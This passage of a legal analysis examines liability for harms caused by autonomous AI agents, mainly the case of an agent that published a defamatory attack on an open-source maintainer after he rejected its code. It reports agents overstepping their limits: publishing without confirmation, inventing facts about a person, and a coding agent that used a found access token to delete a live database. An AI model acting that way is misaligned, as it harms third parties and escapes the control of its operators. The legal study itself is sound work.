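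Treating the agent as an employee would make the operator liable without fault, while treating it as a contractor would usually excuse the operator. The other three analogies depend on what the operator knew and could have controlled, which courts would consider in a negligence case without any analogy.

### Yao's sorting rule

Yao takes the employee and contractor analogies more seriously than most courts are likely to. Under Yao's scheme, a court would not classify a whole incident. It would take the harmful step and ask four questions that a log can answer:

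1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking, such as one that was irreversible, affected other people or had legal consequences?

If the chain is intact but the user never authorised the means, Yao applies the test for independent contractors. Because the user set the goal and the agent chose the method, liability should not fall automatically on the user but on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. If there is no such chain, or the agent pursued a new final aim that no human had seen, Yao calls the episode "autonomous drift" and applies the rule on frolics. The user's vicarious liability then "detaches" entirely, and the developer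 is strictly liable for a defective design. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, but does not classify the step.

The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised means, because paying for it was a way of getting into the event. Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot that moves from ordinary conversation to encouraging self-harm. The Rathbun case falls into both categories. The operator delegated a lawful goal, but the agent drifted when it turned a rejection into a personal attack, then used an unauthorised means when it published the attack without anyone's confirmation.

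The scheme's great merit is that it makes courts examine what happened step by step. Its weakness is that it releases the operator. The rule for contractors is tolerable because a victim can sue the contractor, but a victim cannot sue software. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, which works much better for Tasklet than for free software such as OpenClaw. Mukherjee and Chang note that the Restatement's strict products liability rules concern commercial sellers and tangible goods. Yao concedes that identifying the liable party does not ensure payment, and would turn to strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds where that party has no money.

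The frolic rule also may not protect the operator, because it removes an employer's liability for the employee's wrong, and Shambaugh's claim would be about the operator's own failure to read the posts. Yao leaves room for such a claim by making the operator's share of liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted. Without that qualification, the scheme would reward operators for giving vague instructions and not monitoring the agent, since an agent drifts more when its operator controls it less.

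California adds a further obstacle, because § 1714.46 forbids a defense very close to "the agent drifted, so my liability falls away." Yao accepts that autonomy is no complete excuse but says the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility. An operator there could use the four questions to argue that the developer should bear a larger share, but not to escape liability altogether.

Yao's rule that missing logs count against whoever controlled them would also hurt the Rathbun operator, who ran the software.

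### Dividing fault between operator and developer

Kolt uses the term "many hands problem" for the difficulty of dividing responsibility among everyone who builds and runs an agent. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Cursor supplied the coding tool, Anthropic the model and another company the cloud storage, and PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, PocketOS recovered its data. If it had not, each of the four companies could have blamed the others for the loss.

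Under the Restatement (Third) on apportionment, a jury dividing fault by percentage should consider how risky each party's conduct was, including whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. A party who foresaw the harm should therefore bear a larger share of fault than one who merely could have foreseen it.

How much a claimant collects depends on the state. Suppose a claimant loses $5,000 in income and suffers $15,000 in damage to reputation, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to an anonymous operator and 30% to the company that built the agent software.

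- Where liability is several, each defendant pays only its own share. The company owes $6,000, and the claimant loses the rest if nobody finds the operator.
- Where it is joint and several, the claimant can collect all $20,000 from the company, which may then pursue the operator for $14,000.
- California mixes the two. Liability is joint for economic loss and several for non-economic loss, and its statute counts injury to reputation as non-economic. The company would owe the $5,000 plus 30% of the $15,000, or $9,500.

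These rules make it worthwhile for plaintiffs to sue everyone involved. Experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect plaintiffs to do this, and expect defendants to claim against one another, as a shop that sold a faulty product might pursue its manufacturer.

A developer can also argue superseding cause, because the operator's carelessness came after the developer's. It could say that no one should blame a model company for an operator who wrote "Don't stand down" and then stopped reading. Under § 34, that argument fails if careless operators were among the reasons to build in safeguards, as they surely are for a company selling agents to the public. The operator can't make the same argument about the developer, because the developer's mistakes came first.

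In the Rathbun case, the operator would probably bear most of the fault. The model companies could argue that they owed Shambaugh no duty, given the usual limits on claims over reputation. Shambaugh would also have to show which company's model wrote the post, because the operator switched between several, and the operator holds the records. OpenClaw's contributors gave away software that came with a warning to limit an agent's access. The operator chose to let this agent publish without asking and told it so in writing. A jury could still assign some fault to a model company, because a coding model that writes a personal attack after a routine rejection is not behaving as its makers intended.

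### Whom lay people blame

Jurors may answer this question differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American adults. In the basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how blameworthy it was, and how foreseeable the outcome was to that party.

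The first 50 participants gave the AI 80.4 for causation and Brown 42.2. They also rated the AI as more blameworthy, at 78.4 against 45, and better able to foresee the result, at 67.9 against 38.1. Later experiments changed the story:

| Version of the story | User's causal score | AI's causal score | Developer's causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | Not in the story |
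| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses to hack, and its developer had skipped adequate safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| AI chooses to hack, and the story separates the language model from the tool that acts | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | Not in the story |

When the user ordered the crime, people held the user more responsible than the machine that carried it out, so they did not simply blame whoever acted last. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money and the man decided to hack the bank. People rated his responsibility at about 92, well above that of the AI that had made the same choice.

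Adding a developer significantly lowered the user's causal score, from 50.9 in a matching version without one, and left the AI's score largely unchanged. In the version with the developer, the user had also gone out shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. Participants still gave him only 25.1 for foreseeability. Separating the model from the tool lowered the user's causal score even further. That result is unfavorable to claimants because OpenClaw agents also consist of a separate model and tool.

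The operator's conduct need only be one factual cause of the harm, and a jury can find the operator negligent while blaming the machine more. An operator's lawyer could still use these findings to bring the developers into the case. The experiments all used the same bank-hacking story, and in the versions where the AI chose to hack, the user, Henry Brown, had asked for nothing more specific than money. He had not written a combative persona file or told the AI to stop asking him. Participants received no legal instructions, did not deliberate, and read as established fact that the AI had "decided, autonomously".

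The high scores for the AI would still trouble a judge, because jurors cannot put the AI on the verdict form. A juror who thinks the agent was 80% responsible must reassign that share to people and companies, or decide that the people were not really at fault. Section 1714.46 stops a defence lawyer from openly inviting jurors to decide that, but they will hear the same facts when the parties argue about foreseeability. A careful judge would tell jurors that they may consider the agent's independence in deciding what the operator should have expected, but not as a reason to excuse the operator.

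## Who is the publisher of what an agent writes?

In a negligence case, the agent's independence mainly affects what the operator should have expected. In a defamation case, it first raises the question of whether the operator published the statement, because defendants are liable only for statements they published. MJ Rathbun's operator denies ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading it before it went online.

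A written defamatory statement is a libel. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's survey from early 2026, lists four things a claimant must prove, and the Rathbun post leaves room for argument about each of them:

| What the claimant must prove | The Rathbun post |
|---|---|
| A false statement of fact about the claimant | The agent named Shambaugh, but much of what it wrote was about his motives |
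| Publication to someone else | Many people read the post, so the dispute is about who published it |
| Fault regarding the truth of the statement | The operator says they had not read it |
| Harm to reputation | Shambaugh replied quickly and thinks his reply worked |

### Is running an agent an act of publication?

"Publication" has a broader meaning in defamation law than in ordinary speech. Under § 577(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person publishes a defamatory statement by communicating it "intentionally or by a negligent act" to anyone except its subject (discussed in Volokh, *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, The Volokh Conspiracy). A letter to one friend counts, as does a bad reference sent to one employer.

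Volokh explains that the words "negligent act" refer to carelessness in communicating a statement, not carelessness about whether it is true, which is a separate question of fault. Someone who writes an accusation and carelessly leaves it where visitors will see it has published it. They have not published it if they keep it in a desk and a visitor unexpectedly finds it.

Shambaugh could argue that the operator communicated the post intentionally, because the operator had told the agent to blog often and respond to comments, and so had set it up to write for the public. Similarly, a newspaper's owner publishes the sports pages without reading them. The operator would answer that they intended posts about code, not an attack on a maintainer, but a newspaper's owner can also publish a libel without intending to.

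The newspaper comparison is incomplete because an owner is responsible for what employees print, and software cannot be an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency helps by treating a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the operator published the post when the program did, much as someone who schedules an email is still its sender if it goes out while they are asleep. The scheduled email is an easier case, though, because the sender wrote it.

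If a court found that the operator did not intend to communicate this post, Shambaugh could still argue that the operator published it through a negligent act. A reasonable person would recognise that whatever an unsupervised agent writes on a public blog will reach readers. The operator resembles someone who arranges for every note in a desk to go straight onto a noticeboard.

The operator's best reply is that the words did not exist when the operator set up the blog, whereas the author of the note in the desk examples knows its contents. A court could decide that nobody can carelessly communicate a statement they have never seen, and § 577 does not plainly rule that out. But that result would be odd, because operators could lower their risk of being treated as publishers by reading fewer of their agents' posts.

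The operator might also claim to be a distributor. Under § 581 of the same Restatement, someone who merely delivers what a third person has published, such as a bookseller, is liable only if they know or have reason to know that it is defamatory. The victim can still sue the third person. An agent is not a person, so treating its operator as a bookseller would leave the victim with no author to sue.

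The careful operator, whose agent was allowed only to submit code but opened a blog on its own, has a much stronger defense. That operator did not mean to communicate anything to the public and may not have been careless in failing to prevent it. If the operator was not careless, the post is like a note that a visitor unexpectedly finds in a desk, and the claim over the original post fails for lack of publication, whether or not the post is true.

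### The developer as publisher

A chatbot company sends its model's answers directly to users, so sending them may itself count as publication. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that a Munich court treated the summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content. With an agent, the model company sends text to the operator's software, where there may be no human reader. The first people to see the Rathbun post probably read it on a blog that the agent had created on its operator's instructions.

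The operator is therefore a more natural publisher of the post than the model company. Clay Calvert, a media law scholar writing for the AEI, a Washington think tank, discusses a related case in which a journalist copies a chatbot's libel into a newspaper article. He thinks the victim has a better chance against the newspaper than against the chatbot's maker, because journalists are supposed to check what they publish. An operator who lets an agent write for the public takes on the newspaper's role, but without editors to check the text.

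Courts still have to decide whether the legal publisher is a system's owner, its developer or its deployer, according to *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), written by two practising lawyers for Bloomberg Government. In an episode of the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Volokh, 2025), the interviewer asked Volokh about a case close to Rathbun, in which a chain of agents posts something on a person's LinkedIn page and the person had no idea what it would post or when. Volokh expected courts to apply familiar rules about carelessness, foreseeability and harm with several causes, but warned that the results might be surprising.

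### Leaving the post up

An operator who did not originally publish a post can later become its publisher. Under § 577(2), a person is liable for the continued publication of defamatory matter if they know it is displayed on property they control and intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove it.

The leading example is *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), in which someone had written on the men's room wall of a California bar that a woman was sexually available. Her husband telephoned and demanded that the bartender remove the words. The bartender was busy and said he would do it when he got round to it, but the words were still there that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find the owners had republished them. An Ohio court took a narrower view in *Scott v. Hull* (1970), reasoning that the owners of a building had done nothing themselves to publish the graffiti on its outside.

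The rule mentions land and chattels, meaning movable things, and a blog is neither. But control is what matters in the cases, and the Rathbun operator had plenty of it, since a short message to the agent would probably have taken the post down. The agent ran for another six days, and its operator knew people were reacting badly.

Shambaugh would need to show what the operator had read and when, because the operator could have known about the reaction without knowing that the post was defamatory. He published his reply by 12 February, and anyone who read it would have learned which claims he disputed. The operator could argue that leaving the post up was reasonable because Shambaugh had asked to keep the account visible, but that request would not make it reasonable to leave the post uncorrected.

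The rule matters most for the careful operator. An operator who finds the unauthorised blog during an evening check and deletes the attack is still not responsible for any publication. An operator who finds it, realises that it is defamatory and leaves it up for a week may be liable for the harm done when others read it later. Section 230 may affect this and every other defamation claim, but it is a separate defence.

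### Is an attack on someone's motives a statement of fact?

Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but much of it may be opinion. In the leading case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), an Ohio sports columnist had written that a high school wrestling coach lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that the column was opinion, but the US Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinions. Adding "in my opinion" to "Jones is a liar" does not help the writer, because readers will assume the writer knows facts showing that Jones lied.

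Among statements commonly called opinion, the Constitution still protects those on matters of public concern that cannot be proved false, and those that no reasonable reader would take literally, such as Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell. Under § 566 of the Restatement (Second), writers are also not liable for an opinion if they state the facts behind it and those facts are not false and defamatory, because readers can then judge for themselves.

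Courts would often treat the agent's guesses about prejudice, fear and "his little fiefdom" as opinion, since readers can see that the writer is speculating about another person's mind. A jury could not test whether someone is guarding a fiefdom. The accusation in *Milkovich* also concerned a state of mind, because lying requires an intention to deceive, but a jury could compare the coach's testimony with what had happened at the match.

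The accusation of hypocrisy is less clear. It rested on Shambaugh's past contributions, which are public. If the agent described them accurately, the accusation was an opinion based on disclosed facts, but any contributions it invented are false statements of fact. Shambaugh says that the agent presented made-up details as facts, and a claim would have to rest mainly on the sentences containing those details.

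The false statements would also have to be serious enough to be defamatory. Volokh points out that not every negative falsehood is, and that the classic examples suggest that someone committed a crime or is incompetent at work. An invented claim that Shambaugh took money to reject the code would plainly qualify, but an invented date for an earlier change he made probably would not, unless it seemed to prove the charge of hypocrisy.

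HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay on the Rathbun case from a German internet research institute, argues that text without a visible human author can seem more objective because no one appears to have an interest in it. The essay does not test this on readers of the Rathbun post. If it is right, people may mistake an agent's confident guess for a finding, which would make the opinion defence a little weaker for an agent than for an angry human blogger. The effect may be smaller for the Rathbun post, which was openly a complaint by a contributor whose work Shambaugh had rejected.

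### Fault when nobody chose the words

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from a newspaper advertisement about the civil rights movement that contained several small errors. The Supreme Court held that a public official could win a libel case only by proving actual malice, that is, a knowing or reckless falsehood. The Court later extended the rule to public figures.

Private people have less to prove under *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A right-wing magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a "Communist-fronter", and its editor had not tried to check the claim. The Court held that states may let a private person win without proving actual malice, but must require some fault. Most states require negligence. Unless claimants prove actual malice, they can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money. In 1985 the Court relaxed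 that limit for statements on purely private matters.

Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the agent attacked him. The operator could argue that he had joined a public controversy by enforcing a policy on AI contributions, but that argument seems weak because he was a volunteer who closed one pull request. His later fame should not count, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure.

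Both standards depend on what somebody knew or should have known, and software has no knowledge in the legal sense. In the Frazier and Volokh interview, Volokh argues that courts should therefore look at the state of mind of the organisation that created and runs the software. This can be hard when the organisation is a company. Adams (2026), a Delaware trial judge, explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a public figure suing an institution must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. An operator working alone does not raise this problem, because only their own state of mind matters.

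A public figure would probably lose a defamation claim against the operator over an agent's first unread post. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth, and held that failing to investigate was not enough. An operator who has not read a statement can hardly have doubted it. The Court admitted that critics could say its test "puts a premium on ignorance", and the test does benefit an operator who never reads the agent's posts.

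In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), however, the Court distinguished failing to investigate from deliberately avoiding the truth. A claimant might argue that the operator's message "you respond, dont ask me" was deliberate avoidance. It reads more like someone avoiding a chore, and nothing suggests that the operator then suspected the agent of lying about anybody. The same message sent a week after the attack would look much more like deliberate avoidance.

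A private figure suing for defamation has to prove only negligence, but that negligence must concern the truth of the statement. This makes defamation slightly harder for Shambaugh to prove than an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. The operator could have seen that the draft was hostile by reading it for five minutes, but finding its false details would have required comparing it with Shambaugh's actual contributions, which might have taken half an hour.

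A publisher who lacks the time to check an accusation can leave it out. Language models are known to invent facts, so an operator who lets one accuse a named person has a specific reason to doubt the accusation that a human columnist's editor may not have. Part of the check can be automated. Volokh suggests that software could print quotation marks only when it finds the quoted words in a source, and could compare each answer with a list of false claims already reported. He proposes this for AI companies, but an operator could add a similar check before an agent's posts go up.

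### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first US court to decide an AI defamation case after hearing the evidence ruled for the AI company. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

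Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025, which means that the case ended without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order at length. She gave three independent grounds, and they apply very differently to an agent's public post:

| Ground | Why OpenAI won | Does it protect the operator of a public post with no disclaimer? |
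|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the answer as stating actual facts | Mostly no |
| Fault | Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice | Not against a private claimant if the operator took no precautions |
| Damages | Walters admitted that he had suffered none | Only if the claimant cannot prove an injury |

The court's ruling on meaning depended heavily on what Riehl knew. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), defamation under Georgia law requires a statement that readers could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. It had warned him that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was newer than its training data. He also had the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he knew the answer was false.

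A stranger who finds a blog post through a search engine has none of these advantages. Even a notice on the blog that an AI wrote it might not prevent liability. Volokh compares such notices with the phrase "rumour has it", which generally does not protect someone who passes on a false accusation. An employer who thinks there is only a 60% chance that an applicant stole from a previous job may still hire someone else. Goldman observes that if general disclaimers defeated liability, they would end this kind of lawsuit.

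Inforrm, a media law blog, adds in a review of the case a year later that Cason's view of readers may become harder to defend as AI improves and people rely on it more. Far more people use AI answers in daily life in 2026 than when Riehl typed his question, but more of them also know that these answers are sometimes made up.

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters did not contest this. Cason also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely because it released a product it knew would make mistakes, since that standard would amount to strict liability.

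That last point helps operators. Shambaugh could not win just by showing that the operator ran a model that sometimes invents facts. He would have to identify a precaution a careful operator would have taken, and he could point to the instruction not to ask before replying. An operator who checked sources, required approval for posts about people and still missed an error could make good use of *Walters*. The Rathbun operator has no comparable evidence of care, unless their choice of models counts.

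Cason also refused punitive damages because Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires. A victim of an agent's statements should therefore request a correction in writing early, even if the agent's own account is the only place to send it.

John Goldberg, a Harvard torts scholar, thinks proof of harm will decide many of these cases. In a review that Volokh reprinted in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he says a private claimant has a strong case if they can show that an employer rejected their job application after reading an AI's false claim. A private claimant who knows only that a certain question produces a libel, but not which friends or colleagues have seen it, would struggle to prove causation and loss.

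Shambaugh falls somewhere between them. He can show that many people read the post, because it became news, but much of the coverage presented him as its victim. He can still claim for distress, which is easier to recover for in defamation than in negligence, because defamation law covers distress that follows from a damaging falsehood.

### Later lawsuits

Other claimants have sued since Walters, some with stronger facts. Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) covers the Illinois case discussed below, and Quinn Emanuel's survey covers the others up to early 2026.

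| Case | What the AI allegedly produced | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (Maryland) | A summary that merged an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name | Sent to private arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | A claim that an activist took part in the attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Illinois suit against Google | A claim that a man was serving a life sentence for murder | Google's motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025 |
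| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota) | A claim that the state attorney general had sued a solar company for deceptive practices | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| *Doe v. xAI* (California) | Sexualised fake images that looked like real photographs | Filed in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | False claims of sexual assault and criminal convictions | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |

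Wolf River Electric has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's summary, and it seeks between $110 million and $210 million. Google showed the summary to the general public, beside links that seemed to support it. No court has yet ruled on whether the summary was defamatory. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late.

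The *Starbuck v. Google* ruling is the most useful of these decisions for someone suing an operator. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly produced between August and October 2025. He says he had complained publicly since 2023 and that Google's legal department received two written notices before any of the 22 appeared. Adams held that these warnings could support a finding of actual malice, because the people responsible might have known of the falsehoods and chosen not to act.

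Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. His main evidence was output from Google's own chatbot stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant lying. Adams allowed the allegation because Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether success is possible, not whether it is likely. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had decided it on a full record of who saw which warning, and because Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement.

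Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. Starbuck must still prove his allegations, and proving actual malice requires clear and convincing evidence.

Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint about one post does not make that post reckless after the fact, but it does warn the operator about later ones. If MJ Rathbun had written a second false attack during the six days after the first, its operator could no longer have claimed to have no reason to doubt what the agent wrote about people.

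The defendants in the table are all companies that offered an AI system to the public, and none of the cases concerns an agent that chose its own target and published an attack on a blog. Publication is easier to prove against the operator of such an agent, because Shambaugh doesn't need a chatbot's estimate of how many people saw the words. Adams cites an appeals court decision under which a claimant need not show that anybody read an article in a periodical in circulation, and a public blog post that journalists discussed is an even clearer case.

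### Responsibility for a statement or for a system

The HIIG essay distinguishes "content responsibility", which is responsibility for a particular harmful statement, from "system responsibility", which is responsibility for building or running a system that can produce such statements. It suggests that system responsibility may suit the Rathbun case better, because no human decided what the agent would write.

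American defamation law considers both the content of the post and the operator's conduct. The claimant must identify a false and damaging statement of fact in the post and show that the operator was at fault. If the operator never saw the text, fault depends on how they ran the agent. Proving that they ran it badly is not enough without a false statement of fact, so the Rathbun operator could have been very careless and still owe nothing if the essay consisted of insults and guesses.

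Pure system responsibility would remove that protection, which is a reason for caution. Suppose an agent published a harsh but accurate article about a company's safety record. If the operator were liable because the system was reckless, the company could recover damages for true criticism, which defamation law would not allow if a human had written the article. A rule about systems would need its own test for harmful content, and that test would probably be much like the one in defamation law.

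HIIG's argument is more persuasive about harm that builds up over time. Search engines index a post, journalists repeat it, and another AI may later use it to describe the person. Defamation law already covers some of this harm. Under § 576 of the Restatement (Second), the original publisher is liable for harm from repetition that they should reasonably have expected. Someone who publishes a post on the open web should expect search engines to copy it. The first operator is much harder to blame for a new falsehood that a chatbot adds years later.

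### Finding an anonymous operator

A claimant who can prove all of this still has to identify the defendant. In a "John Doe" suit, a subpoena to GitHub might produce the account's email address and login records. Those might lead to an email provider or an internet company, which the claimant would also have to subpoena. The operator's anonymous message to Shambaugh might also help identify the operator.

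Courts do not grant these subpoenas automatically, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and some claimants sue only to expose a critic. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out what a claimant should do:

1. Try to notify the anonymous speaker, including by posting a message where the original statement appeared, and allow time to object.
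2. Identify the exact statements at issue.
3. Present enough evidence to support each element of the claim.
4. If those steps succeed, persuade the court that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity.

The company failed because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the final balancing step but still required the claimant to give notice where possible and produce enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment. The court did not require evidence of actual malice, because a claimant can hardly prove what an unknown person was thinking.

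In *Cahill*, a town councilman wanted the name of someone who had written online about his "mental deterioration" and called him paranoid. The court refused because no reasonable reader would have taken the comments as statements of fact. If a judge saw the Rathbun post mainly as a rant about Shambaugh's motives, Shambaugh might likewise never learn who ran the agent. He should therefore focus his application for the operator's name on the invented details and use links to his real contributions to show why each one is false.

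If the Rathbun operator opposed the subpoena by invoking the right to speak anonymously, they would come close to claiming the agent's post as their own words, which would help Shambaugh prove publication. Denying that the words were theirs would weaken their claim to that right. This conflict does not settle the matter, because lawyers can argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, and a judge might protect the decision to run an anonymous agent as expression in itself.

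Giving notice would be unusually easy. The operator had told the agent to check for mentions of itself, so a message on the agent's GitHub page might once have reached the operator within hours. The account is now inactive, but a court would probably still accept a message there, together with an email to the anonymous address, as notice.

Time is a bigger problem. Websites eventually delete login records, so a claimant should ask them to preserve the data before filing anything. Many states, including California and New York, allow only one year to sue for libel, and the post is dated 11 February 2026. In some states, a suit against "John Doe" does not preserve the claim against the real person if the claimant learns the name after the deadline. Where both rules apply, Shambaugh would need to identify the operator by about 11 February 2027.

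## Does Section 230, or a proposed shield like it, protect the people behind an agent?

Shambaugh could identify the operator in time to sue, prove libel and still lose if Section 230 covers the post. Congress passed the statute in 1996 to protect people who host or share other people's words online, and it often ends a case before a court decides whether the words were false. Courts have not settled whether it protects anyone when no human wrote the words.

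Section 230 grew out of two New York decisions about early online services, which the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) recounts. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared CompuServe to a newsstand because it had no editorial control over its forums, so it was liable only for libels it knew or had reason to know about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state judge held Prodigy responsible as a publisher because it moderated its message boards with screening software and "Board Leaders" who deleted offensive messages. A service that moderated its forums therefore faced a greater risk of liability than one that did not. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote the provision that became Section 230 to reverse that result.

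### The three conditions

Under § 230(c)(1), a court may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This protects a defendant only if all three quoted conditions hold.

An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives several users access to a server. Courts have read this broadly to include search engines, social networks, web hosts and employers' networks. Section 230 also protects users of these services, so someone who merely posts on GitHub qualifies.

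A claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker when it attacks a decision that publishers make, such as whether to run something, edit it or withdraw it. In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online*, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts celebrating the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and included Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but strangers rang to threaten him. AOL took the advertisement down, and a similar one replaced it. According to Chief Judge Wilkinson's (1997) summary, Zeran complained that AOL was slow to remove the messages, refused to post retractions and failed to screen for new messages.

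Zeran argued that a service that knows about a libel is like a bookseller who knowingly sells one. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the whole claim, because a bookseller's liability is a kind of publisher's liability. Most federal appeals courts have followed that decision. Under that rule, a website is not liable for knowingly leaving up a stranger's libelous post, even though the tavern in *Hellar v. Bianco* could be liable for graffiti it knew about.

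Under the statute, a person or entity is an information content provider if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Several people can therefore be providers of the same post, and a defendant who helped create it has no protection.

### When has a defendant helped to create the content?

Almost every online post depends on help from somebody else's software, so courts ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for people seeking flatmates made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect those features, because the site itself had designed the questions and filters that allegedly discriminated. Section 230 did protect the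 site for what subscribers wrote in an open box for additional comments. The website won the case four years later, when the court decided that housing discrimination law does not cover the choice of a flatmate.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a gossip site owner known as Nik Richie chose which visitor submissions to publish and added short remarks. Some submissions made sexual claims about Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader, and a jury awarded her $338,000. The Sixth Circuit overturned the award, holding that Richie was not responsible for the false claims in visitors' posts, even though he had encouraged gossip and chosen the posts.

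MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that their position resembles Richie's. The persona file encouraged strong opinions, much as Richie's site encouraged gossip, but nothing in it told the agent to invent details, and the invented details are the parts of the post most likely to be libellous. This argument has some force, but it works only if the invented details came from another person, as they did in Richie's case.

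### Users who pass on someone else's words

Ilena Rosenthal, a health activist, posted another man's article, which accused a doctor of stalking, to internet newsgroups. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected her as a user, even though one of the people suing her said he had warned her that the article was false. The court admitted that its reading of the statute had "disturbing implications", but thought that only Congress could change it.

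Under this rule, the Rathbun operator would probably have been immune if they had found a human's attack on Shambaugh and copied it to the blog, even knowing it was false.

*Batzel v. Smith* (2003) added a limit. A handyman emailed the editor of an art-theft newsletter, claiming that Ellen Batzel, a lawyer, owned paintings looted by the Nazis. The editor made small changes and sent the email to his subscribers. The Ninth Circuit held that these changes did not make him a co-author. But the handyman said he had never meant the email for publication, and the court held that he had "provided" it only if a reasonable editor would have thought he was offering it for publication online.

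### A negligence claim can still be a publishing claim

Zeran lost his negligence suit because courts look at the duty a claim would impose, whatever the claim is called. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a man had posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs. A Yahoo executive promised her that the company would remove them, but it failed to do so for about two months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had carelessly carried out a task it had taken on, because removing content is a publisher's job. She could still sue over the broken promise, because that duty came from the promise.

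Section 230 does not bar some claims about design. Snapchat's "speed filter" let users show their speed on a photograph or video. Three young men died in a car that had reached 123 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the negligent design claim proceed because the claim treated Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, which Snap could have made safer without checking what its users posted.

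In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered at a Charleston church brought negligence and product liability claims, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims because Facebook could have met the duty she proposed only by treating posts differently according to what they said.

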